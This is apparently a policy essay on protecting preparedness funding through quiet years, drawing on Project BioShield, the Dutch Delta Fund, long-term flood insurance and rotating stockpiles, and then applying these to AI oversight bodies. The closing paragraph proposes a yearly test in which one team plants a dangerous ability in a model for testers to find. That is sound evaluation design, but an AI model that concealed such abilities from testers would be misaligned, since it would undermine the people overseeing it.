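A yearly budget gives opponents of a programme a chance to cut it every year. Congress tried to avoid this in 2004 with Project BioShield, a fund that bought new treatments for the national stockpile. Drug companies had little reason to develop these treatments, because the government was their only likely customer and might not buy. Congress provided $5.593 billion at once, to last until 2013. Officials could promise to buy a treatment that still needed up to ten years of development. They could also pay up to half the price as the company reached agreed milestones, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* explains.

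| Budget year | Congress took from the reserve | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | $25 million | Cancelled |
| 2006–2008 | Nothing | – |
| 2009 | $412 million | Early development of treatments, pandemic flu |
| 2010 | $609 million | Early development, basic research |
| 2011–2013 | $415 million a year | Early development |

The reserve was almost untouched for five years, then Congress took nearly $2.3 billion from it over the next five. By 2009 the anthrax letters were eight years old, and the large unspent balance was an easy source of money for other things. About 80% of the money taken still went to developing the same kinds of treatment at an earlier stage, but the transfers left less for buying finished ones.

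The reserve still did better than the yearly budget that replaced it. Officials spent $3.3 billion from it over ten years, or $330 million a year. Congress authorized up to $560 million a year for the five years after 2013 but provided only $255 million for 2014.

The Dutch Delta Fund, which pays for dikes, storm barriers and freshwater supplies, has no fixed end date, and the government regularly extends its budget. In 2016 a minister extended it to 2030 (Delta Programme, *Delta Fund continued up to and including 2030*, 2016). By 2024 it ran to 2038 and held €26.7 billion, or about €1.9 billion a year (Delta Programme, 2024). Regional water authorities, which raise their own taxes, pay half the cost of strengthening the main dikes, and the national government can't drop its half without breaking an agreement with them.

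The government can still weaken the fund in less visible ways. It has withheld the adjustment for inflation, according to a parliamentary paper on berthub.eu. If prices rose 2% a year and the budget stayed the same, the fund would buy 24% less after 14 years. The government can also move money between years. After the fund overspent in 2025, ministers brought €225 million forward from 2027 to cover the gap, according to answers to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch register of official publications.

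A protected budget can also be too small. The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* puts the cost of the work planned from 2015 to 2050 at about €38 billion and the budget at about €29 billion. DutchNews.nl's *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that the Netherlands spends just over €11 billion a year on water in total, about 1% of GDP, and that Co Verdaas, the official who oversees the programme, said in September that the country needs to spend at least twice as much.

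It is hard to tell how much the fund's design explains its survival. Many Dutch people live below sea or river level and see dikes and pumps working every day. Voters elsewhere might have let their government empty a fund with the same design.

### A legal duty to keep paying

Many US mortgage holders in high-risk flood zones lack the flood insurance they are required to have. *Long-Term Property Insurance* (Jaffee, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2010) cites an August 1998 flood in northern Vermont, after which federal officials found that 84% of the affected homeowners in those zones had no flood insurance, although the law required 45% of them to buy it.

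Even assuming the law required every insured owner to buy cover, more than six in ten of the owners it applied to were breaking it. The figure for all homeowners may be lower, because uninsured people are more likely to seek government help after a flood. Lapses are also common elsewhere. Owners of Florida homes had about a million federal flood policies in 2000 and had renewed only a third of them by 2005, though some of the others had moved.

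The rule seems to keep some people insured. According to Resources, half of newly bought policies in 2012 were in the high-risk zones, compared with 72% of policies more than ten years old. But owners in these zones also face more floods, and many of the oldest policies had special low prices, so the rule doesn't explain the whole difference.

Mandatory insurance on mortgaged property fails mostly for lack of enforcement, since regulators fine few banks for failing to check that borrowers are covered. A duty to pay is easier to enforce on a small industry. The US nuclear regulator can check every reactor operator's insurance under the Price-Anderson Act, but nobody regularly checks the insurance on millions of mortgaged properties.

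### Contracts that last longer than a year

Jaffee and colleagues propose flood insurance that lasts 5, 10 or 20 years and belongs to the house, so that a new owner takes over the policy. An owner would then decide once whether to insure, instead of every year. A long contract also changes how people see the risk. They find a 33% chance of a flood within 40 years more threatening than a 1% chance each year, although the two describe the same risk.

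They illustrate a two-year policy with a flood that would do $100,000 of damage and has a 20% chance of happening this year. Next year's chance will turn out to be either 10% or 30%, and experts think there is a 60% probability that it will be 30%. Leaving out the insurer's costs, two yearly policies would cost $20,000 this year and either $10,000 or $30,000 next year. A two-year policy would cost $21,000 each year, which is the same on average.

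If next year's chance turns out to be 10%, the owner will want to cancel and buy the $10,000 policy. The insurer would then keep only the customers whose risk had risen. The contract therefore includes an exit fee of $11,000, which is what the owner would save by leaving. CalPERS had no comparable cost to deter it when it gave its hedge managers 90 days to sell.

A longer contract can also encourage prevention. Suppose raising the house's boiler and wiring costs $15,000 and cuts the damage by $45,000. If premiums reflect the risk, the owner saves $9,000 in the first year and $9,900 on average in the second. An owner who looks only one year ahead won't do the work, but an owner with a two-year policy will.

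Insurers have not offered such policies for several reasons:

- They don't know how climate change will alter the risk over 20 years, so they would have to charge a lot for a fixed price.
- A price that changes with the risk needs a trusted index that neither side can manipulate.
- State regulators often hold home insurance prices down, and an insurer would have to live with that for decades.
- Rating agencies might make insurers hold much more capital against a long promise.

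Insurers also value the freedom to leave a market. In 2009 State Farm threatened to stop selling home insurance in Florida, and it stayed only after the state let it drop 125,000 policies and raise prices by nearly 15%.

Jaffee and colleagues think the government should offer long-term insurance first, as it did with home loans. American mortgages in the 1920s usually lasted one to four years, and banks renewed them until the Depression, when they demanded repayment. Federal agencies then introduced long loans with fixed payments, and private lenders followed. The federal flood programme could introduce long-term policies in the same way, because it sets its own prices nationally and has the Treasury behind it.

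### Supplies that people use every day

Masks and medicines expire in storage, so a rotating stockpile sends its oldest supplies to people who would have bought some anyway and replaces them with new ones. *Masks via Mail* (Watney, 2022) proposes this for the US stockpile. Some drug contracts already work this way, including one for Neupogen, which treats radiation injury and also has ordinary medical uses.

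To keep a stockpile of 85 million masks that last five years, the government would need to pass on a fifth of them, 17 million, each year. If hospitals and builders took them at the normal price, the extra cost would be mostly storage and transport, and no one would face a large replacement bill every five years. That bill is one reason the government didn't refill the stockpile after the 2009 flu pandemic, according to Watney.

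Watney would begin by mailing free masks to the public, at an estimated cost of $280 million a year for 270 million masks, assuming that half of American households order ten masks every quarter. But the United States has about 130 million households, so this would take around 2.6 billion masks a year and cost about $2.7 billion, nearly three times the stockpile's 2024 budget. A smaller scheme that supplied hospitals would be a more realistic start.

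Steady orders also keep factories open. During the 2009 pandemic, the American mask maker Prestige Ameritech spent more than $1 million on equipment and hired 150 workers. Demand had collapsed by the time they were ready, and the company nearly went bankrupt. A factory that runs slowly in normal times keeps its workers trained and its machines working, so it can add shifts in an emergency. It can't help much in the first week, but it is more useful than a stockpile if the emergency outlasts the stock.

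Rotation doesn't work for products that nobody uses in ordinary times, such as smallpox drugs. The government has to buy those, store them and throw them away.

### Reports that show what the money protects

A hedge or a stockpile looks like waste if its accounts list only the cost. The Dutch also publish what their spending protects. The planned pumps at IJmuiden, on the North Sea coast, will cost about €2 billion and protect some 4 million people, which is €500 per person for equipment that should last many years. CalPERS could likewise have reported the cost of its hedge as a share of the assets it protected.

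Verdaas reports every year on progress and on whether the money is enough. The law requires the cabinet to tell parliament how it will respond to his advice, and the cabinet sends its answer with the fund's budget, according to a ministry paper in Officiële Bekendmakingen. Ministers can still refuse to pay more, but they have to do so publicly.

A single progress figure can also hide how much work may remain. The Delta Programme's report for 2026 puts flood protection at 82% of the 2050 goal. Yet the 2024 report estimated that about 2,000 kilometres of dikes might still need work, and that the programme had declared only 219 kilometres safe in its first ten years. At that pace, the rest would take about 90 years. It may take less time, because the programme began with some of the hardest stretches and some of the 2,000 kilometres may need no work.

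Reports also need to say in advance what would justify stopping. Sensible conditions include a price above an agreed limit, new evidence that the hazard is much lower, or equipment that fails a test. A quiet year would count for very little, since in the earlier example ten of them should lower the spending ceiling by only about 9%. Project BioShield's contracts had conditions of this kind. Its first contract, worth $879 million, was for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from the company VaxGen. When VaxGen missed a milestone in 2006, the government cancelled the contract but kept the BioShield fund in place.

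There is little evidence on whether agreeing the conditions early makes a programme last longer, but doing so would at least stop a new head from treating an expected loss as a surprise.

### When the money protects the wrong thing

Protecting a budget from cuts also makes its mistakes harder to correct. Project BioShield could buy only treatments for threats on an official list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents, and more than three-quarters of its spending went to anthrax and smallpox. The stockpile, which ran out of masks in 2020, had a similar bias in its ordinary budget. That budget and related funds spent nearly $5 billion between 2015 and 2021, mostly on the same two diseases, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022).

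A guaranteed budget can also protect poor work. The Dutch dike programme spent only 69% of its money in 2021, partly because of the pandemic, and 59% of its projects' milestones slipped in 2023. The planners blamed environmental rules and staff shortages, but also their own optimism. With yearly budgets, a parliament might have moved the unspent money to something useful. But it might also have cut funding for the dikes because they were behind schedule, which would have left people less safe.

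Reviews on a fixed schedule are one way to keep protection funded through quiet years. The Dutch programme reconsiders its whole strategy every six years, and its second review found this year that carrying on as before was not an option, according to the programme's website (Deltaprogramma, 2026). But the programme's own partners carry out these reviews, and they are unlikely to conclude that they need less money.

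Reviews can also lapse. US health officials used to compare the stockpile with expert recommendations every year, but suspended the process while reorganising the expert group. They bought supplies for 2020 to 2022 using old reviews and their own judgement. GAO found that the next two reviews still left out most of what a 2019 law required. A review needs a legal deadline and someone outside the agency to notice when it doesn't happen.

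Drills test whether the protection works, which a review on paper can't do. If California had set up one of its mobile hospitals each year, officials would have learned early how long setup took without proper upkeep. Dutch local governments run stress tests to find where floods, cloudbursts, heat or drought would do the most damage.

Independent auditors can find problems that managers would rather not publish, but audits help only if someone acts on them. In September 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported in *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* that nearly three-quarters of the freshwater measures it examined from 2015 to 2021 had run late. The measures cost €513 million instead of the planned €365 million. The auditors also found a likely remedy, since projects often kept to schedule when the minister shared the cost and regional authorities joined the planning early.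 But the report came five years after the period ended, and the next round of projects was already late.

### What exists for AI

The EU's AI Office has a firmer legal basis than its British and American counterparts, because the AI Act gives it duties that the Commission can't drop without a new law. The Act doesn't guarantee enough staff to carry them out, though. Britain's AI Security Institute has a multi-year budget, which spares it a yearly fight over funding but still ends on a fixed date. If Congress passes the House bill to write the US testing centre into law, the centre will be harder to abolish, but Congress could still underfund it, as it did Project BioShield, which received less than half its authorised amount in 2014.

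No government has adopted Trout's compulsory fee on AI developers, the catastrophe bonds that Reti and Weil want developers to sponsor, or the industry pool that CSIS outlined. A levy on developers could also pay for testing. It would grow with the industry, and quiet years wouldn't reduce it. A fee of 0.1% of sales would raise $50 million a year from a company with $50 billion in annual sales, five times the US testing centre's budget. The US nuclear regulator already gets most of its money from the companies it licenses. But a testing body that depends on fees from a few companies may hesitate to anger them, so the government should set the rate by law and collect the money itself.

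**Endowed funds.** In October 2025 the non-profit OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for health research and what it called AI resilience, without saying how it would divide the money or when it would spend it. An endowment doesn't need a legislature's approval each year. However, most of the foundation's wealth is its roughly one-quarter stake in OpenAI, so a disaster that ruined the company would also ruin the fund. Public money or a mix of ordinary investments would be safer. OpenAI also broke a promise to give its safety team computing power, which is another reason to want a published timetable.

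Carpenter and colleagues want to copy the US Treasury's terrorism exercise for AI. That exercise has probably lasted because it costs little and insurers have to take part. An AI exercise would also need to be mandatory, for developers, cloud companies and power firms as well as insurers.

Nobody seems to have proposed a public fund for AI preparedness that is extended by a year every year, as the Delta Fund is. Nobody seems to have proposed 10- or 20-year insurance for AI catastrophes either. An insurer could hardly price it, because the hazard might increase severalfold within a few years.

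Nobody seems to have proposed conditions for ending an AI preparedness programme. For a testing body, they could be simple. Once a year, another team could plant a dangerous ability in a model and ask the testers to find it. If the testers failed two years in a row, an outside review would decide whether to replace the staff, change the methods or close the programme. If they succeeded, they would have a result to show the legislature even in a quiet year.
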